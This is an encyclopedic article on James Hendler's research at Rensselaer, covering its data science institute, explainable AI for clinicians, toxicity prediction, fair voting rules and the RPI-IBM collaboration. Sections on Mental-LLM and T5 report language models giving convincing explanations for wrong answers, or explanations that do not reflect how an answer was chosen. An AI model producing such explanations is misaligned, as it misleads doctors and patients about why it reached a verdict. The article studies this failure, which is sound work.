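# Jim Hendler's work at Rensselaer on data science, AI ethics and trustworthy AI

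## Hendler and Rensselaer's data science institute

James Hendler is an American computer scientist and one of the originators of the Semantic Web, an extension of the Web that gives data machine-readable meaning so that programs can combine data from different sources. Since 2007 he has been a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), a technological university in Troy, New York. He has directed a data science institute there, led the university's AI research with IBM (first a health project called HEALS, then a wider collaboration called AIRC) and been founding director of the Future of Computing Institute (FOCI). All of these programmes have had some stated connection with the ethics or trustworthiness of AI, but that does not establish how much of their work dealt with these subjects or how much of it Hendler did himself.

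Hendler studied computer science and AI at Yale and then at Brown, where he took his doctorate, and between the two he earned a master's degree in cognitive psychology and human factors engineering, as RPI recorded in 2013. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *James Hendler*, he was at the University of Maryland from 1986 to 2007, with a spell from 1999 to 2001 as a programme manager and chief scientist at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *The Semantic Web* by Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001), published in *Scientific American*, explained the Semantic Web to general readers; its first author, Tim Berners-Lee, had invented the Web. According to RPI's *James Hendler*, the US government chose Hendler in 2010 as an "Internet Web Expert" to help with data.gov, its open data site, and New York State made him its open data adviser in 2013.

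In 2025 Hendler and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University shared the Feigenbaum Prize, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives every two years for AI research tested in real-world domains. AAAI cited Hendler for contributions to knowledge representation (writing down facts so that a program can reason with them), planning and the Semantic Web. AAAI did not mention ethics in its citation, but Hendler's employer, RPI (2025), said when announcing the prize that transparency and ethical considerations remain central to the IBM collaboration he directs.

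### Linked data and trustworthy AI

The Semantic Web is meant to solve problems like this hypothetical one. A health department publishes clinic records with each clinic's location labeled "zip code", and an environment agency publishes air-quality readings with each monitor's location labeled "postal code". Someone who wants to know how many asthma visits clinics recorded in areas with dirty air needs both datasets, but a program that compares only column names would not match the two location columns.

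The remedy is to write every fact as a triple and then add another triple that connects the two vocabularies. A triple is like the subject, verb and object of a simple sentence, according to URIBurner's summary of the 2001 article.

| Source | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | Clinic 17 | has zip code | 12180 |
| Health department | Clinic 17 | recorded asthma visits | 94 |
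| Environment agency | Monitor 5 | has postal code | 12180 |
| Environment agency | Monitor 5 | has fine-particle level | high |
| Ontology | has zip code | means the same as | has postal code |

A program can now look for monitors with a high reading, find Monitor 5, take its postal code, treat that as a zip code, find Clinic 17 and return the answer, 94. The last row belongs to an ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them, written so that a computer can reason with it. A fuller ontology might add that a clinic is a health facility and that each zip code lies in a county, so the program could also answer questions about health facilities by county. The whole store of facts, in which named relations link one thing to another, is called a knowledge graph. In May 2026 the Tetherless World Constellation, the RPI research group where Hendler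 holds his chair, reported that he had received a lifetime achievement award from the knowledge graph field, on the 25th anniversary of the *Scientific American* article.

The method is only as good as the linking statements. A person decided that "zip code" and "postal code" mean the same thing, which is true within the United States but not once somebody adds monitors from Canada.

Trustworthy AI is AI whose behaviour people have good reason to rely on. The good reason matters because people can trust a system that fails them or distrust one that works. Researchers usually divide trustworthiness into several properties. Explainability is how well a person can get a correct and useful account of why a system gave a particular output. Fairness means that the system does not unjustifiably disadvantage some groups of people. Robustness means that it keeps working when its inputs are unusual,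 noisy or chosen to mislead it. Privacy means that personal data is used only in ways people agreed to. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for what the system does and can put it right.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A lender's program that refuses loans by zip code could give every applicant a true and clear explanation and still be unfair, if zip codes correlate with race. Knowledge graphs help mainly with explainability, because a user can inspect the rows that led from question to answer. They help much less with fairness, because the table above would not show that the poorest asthma patients never reach Clinic 17.

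### A centre without its own faculty

RPI's data institute began in 2012, when the university's president, Shirley Ann Jackson, asked Hendler to help create and run a centre for big data, AI and data science. They settled on a "virtual center", a small organisation that would help people in every department use shared facilities and knowledge. In *Director's Message*, an undated account on the institute's website, Hendler explains that they rejected the more obvious design, a separate unit with its own professors, because it would have pulled faculty out of their departments, when the aim was to spread this kind of research across the whole campus. The virtual center gave the institute breadth, but it also meant that most of the research done under the institute's name would belong to people who didn't work for it, which makes the institute's own contribution hard to isolate.

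The Rensselaer Institute for Data Exploration and Applications (IDEA) opened on 13 June 2013. In *The Rensselaer IDEA* (2013), RPI said it was investing $60 million and involving more than 12 departments across its five schools, and promised new faculty posts and seed money for projects. Lucas (2013) gave the same sum in *Rensselaer Has A New Idea*. O'Connell (2013) described a $100 million initiative in *'Big data' viewed as important driver of upstate innovation*, but RPI's figure is safer because the money was its own. The GovLab's *Big Data and Academia* grouped IDEA with two other new university centres that applied big data to urban problems, one of them at New York University.

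IDEA joined four existing RPI facilities: a supercomputing centre, a copy of IBM's question-answering system Watson, a performing arts centre with large immersive displays, and a biotechnology centre. Hendler's 2014 slides, *Big Data Meets Computer Science*, list graduate projects for IDEA's work with each one. With the supercomputing centre, students worked on simulations of whole populations. With the arts centre, they worked on visualisation tools that several people could use at once. Students on the Watson project studied how to move from answering questions to exploring open data on the Web, and those on the biotechnology project studied whether semantics and big data together could find new medical uses for already approved drugs.

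That last question is the clinic example on a larger scale, and it shows what IDEA could offer a researcher who was not a computer scientist. Such a researcher first has to find the data. Hendler's slides outline a campus service in which researchers deposit a dataset, receive a permanent identifier for it and record its title, author, licence and keywords so that others can search for it. The researcher then has to combine the data, using ontologies, and finally explore them. For exploration, IDEA had the Campfire, an immersive display that Eric Ameres and collaborators had built at the arts centre, according to Rensselaer IDEA's faculty profiles.

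Rensselaer IDEA's *FOCI and IDEA Computing Resources* describes a computing cluster with standard software for statistics and machine learning. Researchers could develop a program there before moving it to RPI's supercomputer. Projects with outside funding used the cluster free of charge.

Hendler names IBM, the research organisation MITRE, the United Health Foundation and the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron as founding sponsors. Rensselaer IDEA's longer list includes the Gates Foundation, General Electric, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, the publisher Elsevier, New York State and a project that monitors Lake George.

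### "The Science of Data Science"

Fox and Hendler set out IDEA's intellectual programme a year after the institute's launch in *The Science of Data Science* (2014), a three-page commentary in the journal *Big Data*. Peter Fox, the first author, was an RPI professor of earth science and computer science and a member of IDEA. RPI's *What Data Science Needs* (2014) summarises their argument that university data science courses taught statistics, visualisation and programming but missed the hard problems. The commentary describes four of these problems.

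One problem is scale, which involves more than the size of the data. A study of how traffic affects air pollution needs data about both city roads and molecules, and has to relate processes at both levels. Another problem is sampling. Instruments take readings at different rates and at separate moments, even when the thing they measure changes continuously, so two series may not line up well enough to support any mathematical relation between them. Fox and Hendler thought this problem was especially acute in interdisciplinary research.

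The third problem is error, which can come from inaccurate measurements, poor sampling or the cognitive biases of the people who use the data. They called for new models of abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for an observation. If a pollution sensor's readings halve overnight, traffic may have fallen or the sensor may have broken. A program that reasoned abductively would generate both hypotheses and test them, for instance by checking nearby sensors. The fourth problem is infrastructure for storing, searching and combining data, for which they proposed semantic technology, Hendler's own field.

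All four rested on their claim that data science must go "beyond reporting the correlative results of data analytics" to causal models that can predict and prescribe. Linking the clinic's data with the monitor's can show that asthma visits are high where the air is dirty, but a city thinking of closing a road still would not know whether the closure would help. Dirty air may cause the asthma, or the cause may be poor housing that stands near busy roads.

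Fox and Hendler named policy making, along with scientific understanding and engineering, as something that rests on causal models, so policy depends on good data science. Ethics is not among the four challenges, and the "cognitive biases" in the third are sources of scientific error, not unfair treatment of groups of people. Some of the agenda still bears on trustworthy AI, since a system that checks its own inputs for faults is more robust and a causal model gives a better explanation than a correlation does. But Fox and Hendler argued for these things because they make for better science. In *The Anatomy and Physiology of Data Science*, Fox (2014) instead complained of private-sector hype and of too little innovation in how universities taught the subject.

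### How much of it was ethics?

In the week of the institute's launch, O'Connell reported that Hendler was calling for a serious discussion of data ethics. RPI's announcement had named seven areas of emphasis, including health-care analytics, cybersecurity and public policy. By 2014 Hendler's slides listed eight, and the policy heading had become "Policy, Ethics and Open Government".

The projects lean further towards application. Those featured on Rensselaer IDEA's website include several on COVID-19, one on the social determinants of mortality and one on teaching health informatics. The mortality project concerns justice because it deals with unequal outcomes among people, but it does not study whether an AI system treats people fairly. RPI has filed news under the institute's name about a $363,343 blockchain grant, research on circadian rhythms and the university's response to the pandemic.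 Hendler's slides show only one course with "ethics" in its title even in the related master's programme in information technology, which Fox directed by then. The course, an elective on industrial modelling, belonged to a concentration designed for naval officers and not to the one in data science.

Some people with ties to IDEA work on trustworthiness. Its faculty profiles include Jason Kuruzovich, who studies algorithmic fairness and AI in hiring, and Radoslav Ivanov, who works on safe autonomous systems and on verifying neural networks. Kristin Bennett, an associate director of IDEA, discussed moral issues in AI on a podcast that IDEA posted. But affiliates of a virtual centre bring their own research programmes, so a profile on the website is weak evidence that IDEA funded or prompted the work. On this record, IDEA was an applied data science institute whose director thought ethics important,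 rather than a centre for AI ethics.

In his *Director's Message*, Hendler writes that IDEA helped bring in new research funding, with annual spending above $10 million and a total portfolio of more than $50 million. He must have written this in or after 2019, since he mentions that AIRC became associated with IDEA that year, and probably no later than 2022, since he thanks Jackson as the sitting president. The figures are his own, and they don't show what the projects found, whether anyone used the results, or what share of the money went to policy or ethics.

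"Helped" is also vague. A biologist who used IDEA's cluster might have won the same grant without it. RPI's supercomputing centre counts the outside research it supports in the same way, so it could have included that grant in its own total.

### After the 2024 reorganisation

FOCI, founded in 2022, overlapped with IDEA from the beginning, so much that IDEA renamed its computing cluster the "FOCI Cluster". Two years later RPI's president announced that the university would integrate its research computing organisations into FOCI, under vice president John Kolb, with Christopher Carothers, head of the supercomputing centre, as chief scientist. The president did not mention IDEA by name. Hendler had asked to step down as FOCI's director to concentrate on research and teaching.

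The institute survived. By March 2026 the cluster was again called the "IDEA Cluster", according to Rensselaer IDEA's *IDEA Cluster Access*, with priority for researchers and for students in courses that IDEA sponsors, and RPI's faculty directory still listed the institute. However, the staff are now in the RPI Future of Computing Institute (FOCI), whose 2026 staff list includes John Erickson, who controls access to the cluster, and Michele Murray, whom Hendler had thanked as IDEA's administrator. Rensselaer IDEA's notices from the winter of 2024–25 are mostly for user groups in quantum computing and the statistics language R.

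Hendler seems to have left IDEA. RPI's current profile lists him as acting head of cognitive science and director of the IBM collaboration, with no post at IDEA. The National Academy of Public Administration still lists him as IDEA's director, but that listing may be out of date, since it also names him as director of FOCI, a post he gave up in 2024. IDEA now seems to be mainly a computing service, run by FOCI's staff, with some teaching.

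## Research on explaining AI decisions, in health and beyond

While running IDEA, Hendler also led the Center for Health Empowerment by Analytics, Learning, and Semantics (HEALS), where RPI and IBM researchers later studied how AI systems can explain their recommendations. The five-year collaboration aimed to help patients and clinicians prevent and manage chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. RPI's *IBM and Rensselaer Team To Research Chronic Diseases With Cognitive Computing* (2017) announced the center on 17 May and named Hendler as director. The researchers planned to combine medical knowledge with data about individuals from questionnaires, fitness trackers and social networks.

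In the announcement, Hendler emphasised giving clinicians information customised to each person's medical, environmental and work or life situation. Henry Chang, who coordinated HEALS at IBM, wanted the project to find personal risks that people could act on. Neither mentioned explanation, but Hendler and his co-authors later made it part of the argument. Seneviratne, Das and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* that doctors accept a computer's recommendation only if they see it as relevant to their patient, trust the quality of the research behind it and know that the people studied resembled their patient. Doctors who get too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore them.

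Explanation was one of several research topics in HEALS. Of the nine publications RPI selected for the project's web page, three are about food and recipes and two are about explanation. Hendler is not an author of any of them.

### The Explanation Ontology

One of those two, by Hendler's colleagues at RPI and IBM, is the centre's main work on explanation. In *Explanation Ontology*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) complained that most methods for explaining machine learning show only which inputs mattered most to a model. That helps an engineer debug the model, but a doctor may want to know, for example, which studies support a drug. They took nine types of explanation from the literature and wrote them as an ontology, so that a program can look up which type answers a question and what information that type needs. The table lists the nine types, with the questions adapted to a doctor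 treating diabetes.

| Type | Question | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Which earlier patients got this advice? | A similar past case that has an explanation |
| Contextual | What in this patient's wider situation prompted the advice? | Information beyond the explicit inputs |
| Contrastive | Why Drug B over Drug A? | Two recommendations and the facts behind each |
| Counterfactual | What if the patient's blood sugar were higher? | Changed inputs and the recommendation that results |
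| Everyday | Why does this drug make sense? | An account that fits the doctor's general knowledge |
| Scientific | Which studies support this drug? | Evidence from the research literature |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if the patient took it? | A working imitation of the situation |
| Statistical | What share of such patients recovered? | Numerical data on outcomes |
| Trace-based | What steps led to this drug? | A record of the system's reasoning |

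People do most of the matching before the system runs. According to a companion paper, *Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020), the designer first interviews future users and lists the questions they ask. The designer then assigns each question to a type, looks up that type's "sufficiency conditions" (the last column of the table) and finds a source for every item. A running system can also query the ontology. For example, if the system has ranked several drugs by comparing them, the ontology returns "contrastive" as the type of explanation the system can offer.

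Chari and colleagues worked through the question "Why Drug B over Drug A?" for a patient with high blood sugar. Answering it requires a contrastive explanation, so the system needs two recommendations and the facts behind each. It deduces from the patient's record that Drug A is not enough, and from the diabetes guidelines that Drug B is preferred. It then links both results to the question so the doctor can see what supports B and what rules out A. If the doctor then asks what would change if the patient were also at risk of artery disease, the system needs to give a counterfactual explanation. It has to add the new risk factor, consult the guidelines again and report the drug it now recommends.

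The sufficiency conditions ensure that an explanation has all its parts, but not that the parts are true. If the patient's record is wrong or the guideline is out of date, the system can still produce a complete explanation of a bad recommendation.

The evaluation did not test this either. The researchers wrote five questions that a system designer might ask, such as what a scientific explanation consists of, and showed that the ontology could answer them. Earlier, three diabetes specialists had described their needs, and clinicians had then walked through a prototype. The team had written some of the prototype's explanations in advance, so the exercise showed which explanations doctors want, not whether a machine could produce good ones. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) builds on a later, general-purpose version of the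 ontology.

It is uncertain which types of explanation doctors prefer. Chari and colleagues reported that everyday and contextual explanations made up more than half of what clinicians needed. Three years later, Seneviratne and colleagues, apparently describing the same study, named contrastive, counterfactual and contextual explanations as the most common, so only the contextual type appears in both accounts.

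### Trying explanations on doctors

The HEALS researchers next tried to build contextual explanations. *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (2021) described a diabetes prototype evaluated only by a clinical researcher who had also advised on the work. A larger study followed, again without Hendler as an author. In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (2023), Chari, Acharya and colleagues trained a neural network on insurance claims to predict whether someone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease within a year. They used a standard method called SHAP to estimate how much each of the patient's characteristics had contributed to the predicted risk, then used language models to search the American Diabetes Association's guidelines for passages that would put the prediction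 in context.

The search worked much better for drugs than for diseases. On six questions about diabetes drugs, the first passage retrieved by BERT, an early language model, was relevant 91% of the time. On 71 questions about the diseases that had raised a patient's risk, it was relevant 47% of the time. Adding medical knowledge improved the ranking of later passages but did not improve the first one. A doctor who asked about a disease would therefore have first seen an irrelevant passage more often than not, even though it came from a highly respected source.

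The researchers then showed a dashboard to four clinicians, one at a time, and asked them to imagine they were about to treat the patients shown on it. All four saw value in connecting the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. One had learned something about coeliac disease. But the panel also asked how a skull fracture could increase the risk of kidney disease. The fracture may have raised the model's score, perhaps because it was associated with something else in the patient's history. If so, the explanation was correct but gave the doctor nothing to act on.

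The study measured retrieval accuracy and collected opinions. It did not compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations, and nobody used the dashboard to treat a real patient.

### Evidence behind a recommendation

Hendler co-wrote the 2023 paper on clinical decision support with eleven others. Seneviratne and colleagues built tools that let a doctor check where a recommendation came from, instead of trying to explain a neural network. One tool attaches a source to each treatment rule. An existing diabetes ontology had rules for choosing drugs but did not record their sources, so the team matched the rules by hand to the American Diabetes Association's recommendations, and a medical expert checked the matches. A doctor can then see which studies support a suggestion and how recent it is.

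A second tool compares the patient with the people in those studies. The team encoded data on the participants of 41 studies that the diabetes guidelines cite, including their ages, blood pressure and blood sugar. In one example, a chart made it easy to see that a patient was younger than the study's age range. The data can also reveal gaps in the guidelines. Three quarters of the studies included African-American patients, but only about half considered adults over 70.

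The third tool stages breast cancers under both the seventh and eighth editions of the US staging manual, and shows whether a patient's stage has changed and why. The seventh edition yielded 19 criteria and the eighth yielded 407, because the eighth includes tumour biology as well as size and spread.

These explanations give doctors a better reason to trust the system than a list of influential inputs does, because doctors can trace them to evidence outside the system. They also suit systems that reason from written rules, where the cited rule is what produced the recommendation. It is unknown whether doctors would use them. The researchers expected their tools to save time and increase trust, but they described the system as a prototype that still needed studies with real users. The one clinical expert who guided the work was also a co-author.

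### Explaining why a molecule looks toxic

In *Accurate clinical toxicity prediction using multi-task deep neural nets*, Sharma, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to predict whether a candidate drug would be toxic in people, a common reason for drugs to fail. Because a neural network has no written rules to cite, they had to explain its predictions from the outside. Hendler was one of the seven authors, who included chemical engineers at RPI and researchers at IBM.

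They used three sets of data. The first covered about 8,000 molecules in twelve laboratory tests on cells. The second recorded whether each of 42,639 chemicals was acutely toxic to mice when swallowed. The third, on people, covered only 1,491 drugs, which had either been approved or failed clinical trials because of toxicity. They trained one kind of network on each set separately and another on several sets together, so that the larger sets could help with predictions for the smallest.

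The researchers measured each model by the chance that it would score a random toxic molecule above a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. For toxicity in people, the best earlier model on a standard benchmark had reached 0.832. A network that learned from all three sets reached 0.991, and one that left out the mouse data reached 0.994. The researchers concluded that animal data add little to this prediction, which matters for efforts to reduce animal testing, though they had tried only one kind of animal data.

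To explain a prediction, they adapted an IBM technique called the contrastive explanations method. It looks for two things: the smallest set of substructures in the molecule that is enough to produce the prediction, and the smallest set of missing substructures that would reverse it. For the missing ones, a program searches for the change δ to a molecule x that minimises

c · f(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

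The first term stays large until the change has flipped the prediction by a set margin. The other two grow as the change gets bigger, and the β term favours changing only a few substructures. c and β set the balance between these aims. A typical explanation from the cell data might be that a molecule looks safe because it contains a small oxygen group and lacks a group containing mercury.

The method found many substructures that chemists associate with toxicity, such as aromatic amines. But for the mouse data, the substructures it linked to toxicity matched known toxic ones no more often than those it linked to safety. The most common explanation for a "toxic" prediction was a fragment of carbon, which is in nearly every drug and gives a chemist almost no information.

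The researchers also explained a simpler network than the ones with the best scores, because the most accurate networks used a learned representation of each molecule that people can't read. The simpler network took a list of substructures as input. They examined only its correct predictions, so it is unclear what an explanation looks like when the network is wrong. For toxicity in people, the test set had only one or two toxic molecules, so the researchers left "toxic" predictions out of that part of the analysis. The small number also makes the near-perfect accuracy less reliable than it looks. They did not test whether the explanations helped chemists choose safer drugs.

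### Do human explanations help a model?

Researchers often train AI systems to give explanations by showing them ones that people have written, on the assumption that these are good. Yao, Sen and colleagues, including Hendler, tested that assumption in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023). They counted an explanation as good if it helped a model get the right answer. AIRC, Hendler's wider collaboration with IBM, funded the work.

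They took five public datasets in which people had explained the correct answers. Three consisted of commonsense questions (CoS-E, in two versions, and ECQA). One asked how two sentences relate logically (e-SNLI), and one asked which of two sentences goes against common sense (ComVE). For each dataset they trained one model on the questions alone and another on the questions with the explanations. They then tested the first model both with and without explanations. These are the results for T5, a language model from Google:

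| Dataset | Trained and tested without explanations | Trained without, tested with | Trained and tested with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.591 |
| CoS-E, newer version | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.197 |
| CoS-E, older version | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.284 |

The score in the last column, which they named Treu, adds two gains over the first column: one from using explanations in both training and testing, and one from using them only in testing. For ECQA this is (0.989 − 0.572) + (0.746 − 0.572) = 0.591. The five datasets ranked in the same order with a second model, BART, whereas an older measure that uses only the second gain swapped the bottom two.

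Human explanations do not always help AI models. A model trained without explanations did far worse on the ComVE dataset when it was given them, perhaps because many of them contain negations. Models trained with explanations benefited from those in every dataset, even CoS-E, whose explanations earlier researchers had dismissed as poor.

The near-perfect result on ECQA calls for caution because people wrote these explanations knowing the correct answer, and an explanation can simply give the answer away. Such an explanation is no use for a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. Yao and colleagues also warned that a high score does not mean people would find the explanation good. Their score measures how much an explanation helps the model, not how well it serves a patient or doctor.

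One of their preliminary experiments bears more directly on trust. When T5 had to write an explanation along with its answer, its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on the older CoS-E and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA. The researchers pointed out that a model trained this way does not explicitly use its explanation to choose the answer. The explanation may therefore seem to give the reason for the answer when it does not.

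### Can an explanation justify trust?

An explanation gives people a good reason to rely on a system if it helps them tell the right outputs from the wrong ones. If it makes both look equally convincing, it increases people's trust without giving them a better reason for it.

*Mental-LLM* (2023), a study led by Xuhai Xu with Hendler as a co-author, tested how well language models judge people's mental health from social media posts. The researchers found cases where models gave convincing explanations for wrong answers, which they called "falsely reasonable". In one post, somebody calmly described getting nervous before job interviews and asked for other people's thoughts. The correct label was "not stressed", but GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, FLAN-T5, all answered that the writer was stressed and cited the interview nerves as evidence. Someone who had not seen the post could easily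 have believed their reasoning. The researchers presented only a few examples and did not test for the problem systematically, so the study does not show how often it happened.

The researchers also gave two smaller models extra training on mental health data, and one of them then beat GPT-4 on all six tasks. But neither model could give reasons after this training, because the training had taught them only to produce labels. A clinic choosing between these systems would have had to choose between the more accurate one and the one that could offer an explanation, which might be false.

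Patients can also draw false conclusions from an explanation that is accurate but incomplete. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested four kinds of explanation of a single diabetes prediction model on people without medical training, and found that they over-interpreted information the explanations left unspecified.

Explanations can still be useful. A doctor who sees a skull fracture listed as a cause of kidney risk has a reason to doubt the prediction, and that doubt may be more useful than the prediction. But the HEALS papers and Hendler's own do not show that explanations improve care. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations, count how many of the wrong ones the clinicians caught, and then follow what happened to the patients.

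Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so the error rates in these papers are out of date. Measuring whether an explanation helps its reader is still difficult. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), researchers had 12 people rank 120 explanations that a model generated while checking 40 factual claims, half of them from a health dataset. The participants judged helpfulness, coverage, repetition, consistency and overall quality. Such rankings show which explanations people prefer, but a reader can prefer an explanation and still miss that the model's verdict is wrong.

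## The IBM collaboration and its trustworthy AI projects

In 2018, a year after announcing HEALS, RPI and IBM began a wider AI programme, the Rensselaer-IBM Artificial Intelligence Research Collaboration (AIRC). It was part of IBM's AI Horizons Network, through which IBM researchers worked with professors and graduate students, according to the programme's *Collaboration History*. In 2024 the partners renewed the agreement, added research on chips and quantum computing, and renamed the programme the Future of Computing Research Collaboration (FCRC).

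### How the collaboration works

RPI professors and IBM researchers propose projects jointly and usually lead them together. The RPI-IBM Future of Computing Research Collaboration reports that more than 35 professors and about 40 IBM researchers took part between 2018 and 2023. They wrote over 100 papers together. The programme paid for more than 200 research terms for close to 100 graduate students, many of whom spent a summer in an IBM laboratory.

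The agreement also led RPI to hire more AI specialists. RPI's *Experts Join Rensselaer-IBM Artificial Intelligence Research Collaboration* (2020) announced the first four, who worked on machine learning, social media data, new materials and disinformation. Hendler, by then AIRC's director, said in the announcement that AIRC's "very wide range of problems" included building trust in AI systems, and he also mentioned mathematical optimisation and uses in science and engineering.

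*AIRC Joint Research* lists "Trusted AI" first among seven research areas. The others are algorithms, automation, natural language processing, human-centred AI, computing infrastructure and applications. FCRC has four tracks: AI algorithms, the joint design of AI hardware and software, semiconductors, and quantum computing. Trust is no longer a separate area, although FCRC names "advancing AI safety and trust" as one aim of the algorithms track.

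RPI's web pages list different current posts for Hendler. *People of AIRC* still lists him as director of both AIRC and the Future of Computing Institute (FOCI). The FCRC staff page lists him as director of FCRC and John Kolb as head of FOCI, which fits FOCI's change of leadership in 2024 and is almost certainly right. Hendler also leads the AI algorithms track with IBM's Pin-Yu Chen.

### Counting the trust projects

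FCRC's project list gives titles and investigators for each year from 2019 to 2026, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the programme concerned trust. The table below counts a project if its title names ethics, fairness, bias, trust, explanation, interpretability, robustness, safety, privacy or alignment (making an AI system behave as people intend) as a concern of AI research. It also counts projects whose titles name a threat to one of these, such as an attack on a model or the failure of an AI agent. It excludes a 2026 project on "secure and resilient supply chains" because the title refers to the security of supply chains, not of AI.

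| Year | Projects | Counted | Share | Subjects of the counted projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 0 | 0% | None |
| 2020 | 8 | 3 | 38% | Attacks on models; ethical group decisions; bias and misinformation |
| 2021 | 10 | 3 | 30% | Trust in cybersecurity; interpretable similarity measures; ethical group decisions |
| 2022 | 11 | 5 | 45% | Fairness audits; robustness; secure shared training; two on interpretable models |
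| 2023 | 10 | 6 | 60% | Fairness audits; explainable and fair models; explainable transfer learning; safe learning; two on robustness |
| 2024 | 30 | 4 | 13% | Language model safety; privacy; alignment; robust compression |
| 2025 | 31 | 2 | 6% | Interpretable time-series models; alignment of multimodal models |
| 2026 | 35 | 3 | 9% | Agent alignment; agent failures; safeguards |

The 2026 figure leaves out one duplicate row. A few decisions could have gone the other way, because the 2020 project on bias seems to concern bias in misinformation more than bias in AI, and "alignment" in the 2025 title might mean matching pictures with text.

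The share of projects on trust fell sharply in 2024, when chip and quantum projects began to fill much of the list. It also fell within the AI track alone. The RPI-IBM Future of Computing Research Collaboration's *AI Algorithms* lists 11 projects for 2024, three of them on trust, and eight for 2025, two of them on trust. That is about a quarter in both years, close to the 2021 level but less than half the 2023 level, though with so few projects one or two titles make a large difference.

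RPI calls transparency and ethical considerations central to the collaboration, but research on them made up a small part of the 2025 list. They may well influence how researchers carry out other projects.

The list may be incomplete, especially for the early years. One 2021 title breaks off after "Towards a General Framework", and no title clearly matches the study of human explanations by Yao and colleagues, which AIRC funded. FCRC also reports 24 new projects in its first year, while the list has 30 for 2024, perhaps because some continued from earlier. Titles also describe only what projects intended to do, so whether "robust" appears in a title doesn't show whether the project made anything more robust.

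RPI professor Ali Tajer was an investigator on a counted project every year from 2020 to 2024. Hendler was an investigator on one, in 2023.

### Fairness in group decisions

Lirong Xia of RPI and Francesca Rossi of IBM led a 2020 project on "embedding ethical guidelines" in AI that makes decisions for groups, and a similar one in 2021. Both co-wrote *Learning to Design Fair and Private Voting Rules* (Mohsin, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which acknowledges AIRC's support. The paper does not name the project, but the subject and the investigators match.

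The paper turns one ethical guideline, that a decision should not benefit one group much more than another, into something a computer can calculate. In its main example, 100 people rank three options. They belong to two groups, one of 80 and one of 20. Each person gets a benefit of 2 if their first choice wins, 1 if their second choice wins and 0 if their last choice wins. The imbalance of an option is

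|W₁ − W₂| / W

where W₁ and W₂ are the two groups' average benefits and W is the average for everyone.

| Option | Average, group of 80 | Average, group of 20 | Average, everyone | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.625 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Maximising the average benefit means choosing option A, which everyone in the smaller group ranked last. Option B gives the whole population only slightly less benefit and is much better balanced.

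Minimising imbalance alone would be a bad rule, however, because an option that everybody ranks last benefits neither group, so it has zero imbalance and counts as perfectly fair. Mohsin and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the least imbalanced option among those whose average benefit is at least α times the best available. If α is 0.9, the minimum average benefit here is 1.17 and B wins. If α is 0.95, the minimum is 1.235 and only A qualifies. The rule makes the trade-off between average benefit and fairness explicit, but somebody still has to make the ethical decision of what α should be.

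They also trained a program to choose winners, using 2.4 million simulated elections. The "correct" answer was the fairest option in some elections and the option that beat every rival head to head in others. The resulting rules picked head-to-head winners almost as often as Copeland's method, an established rule that always picks such a winner if there is one, and they were fairer on average.

A rule like this has to know which group each voter belongs to, so the vote is no longer anonymous. To protect voters, the researchers had the system keep each ballot with probability p and otherwise replace it with a random one:

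p = (e^ε − 1) / (k + e^ε − 1)

Here k is the number of possible ballots, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 3 and a ballot that names one of four options, the system keeps about 83% of ballots. If voters had to rank all four options, there would be 24 possible ballots and the system would keep only 44%. The researchers therefore proposed collecting no more information than the rule needs. *Learning to Design Fair and Private Voting Rules (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version from 2023, reports that this level of privacy reduces both fairness and average benefit by 5–15%. The noise hides how people voted but not which group they belong to.

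All the experiments used simulated votes, and the researchers assumed that everyone benefits equally from getting their first choice. They also pointed out that a decision can be fair to men and women and still be unfair to a racial minority.

The same investigators did survey real people for *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas* (Mohsin, Kang and colleagues, 2022), which may have come from the same project. They asked 673 people who should get the only life jacket on a crashing plane, and collected 20,190 comparisons between pairs of passengers. Simple priority lists, such as "the younger person first, then the one with more dependants", predicted people's choices about as well as neural networks did. This is encouraging for explainability because anyone can read such a list and object to it, although predicting people's choices accurately does not show that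 those choices are right.

### Separate models that correct answers

Companies usually align each language model separately and have to repeat much of the work for the next one. Alex Gittens of RPI and Mikhail Yurochkin and Mayank Agarwal of IBM led a 2024 project called "Correctors and Selectors", on alignment tools that work across models. All three co-wrote *Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges FCRC's support and calls its correcting models "correctors" in some of the prompts.

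An aligner is a small language model that takes a question and another model's answer and writes a better answer. A second small model, the inspector, scores that other model's answer between 0 and 1, and the system calls the aligner only if the score is below 0.5. The researchers trained three pairs, for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness. The system starts with the aligner whose inspector gives the lowest scores. The inspectors then score the new answer, and the system moves on to the next aligner if the answer still needs it.

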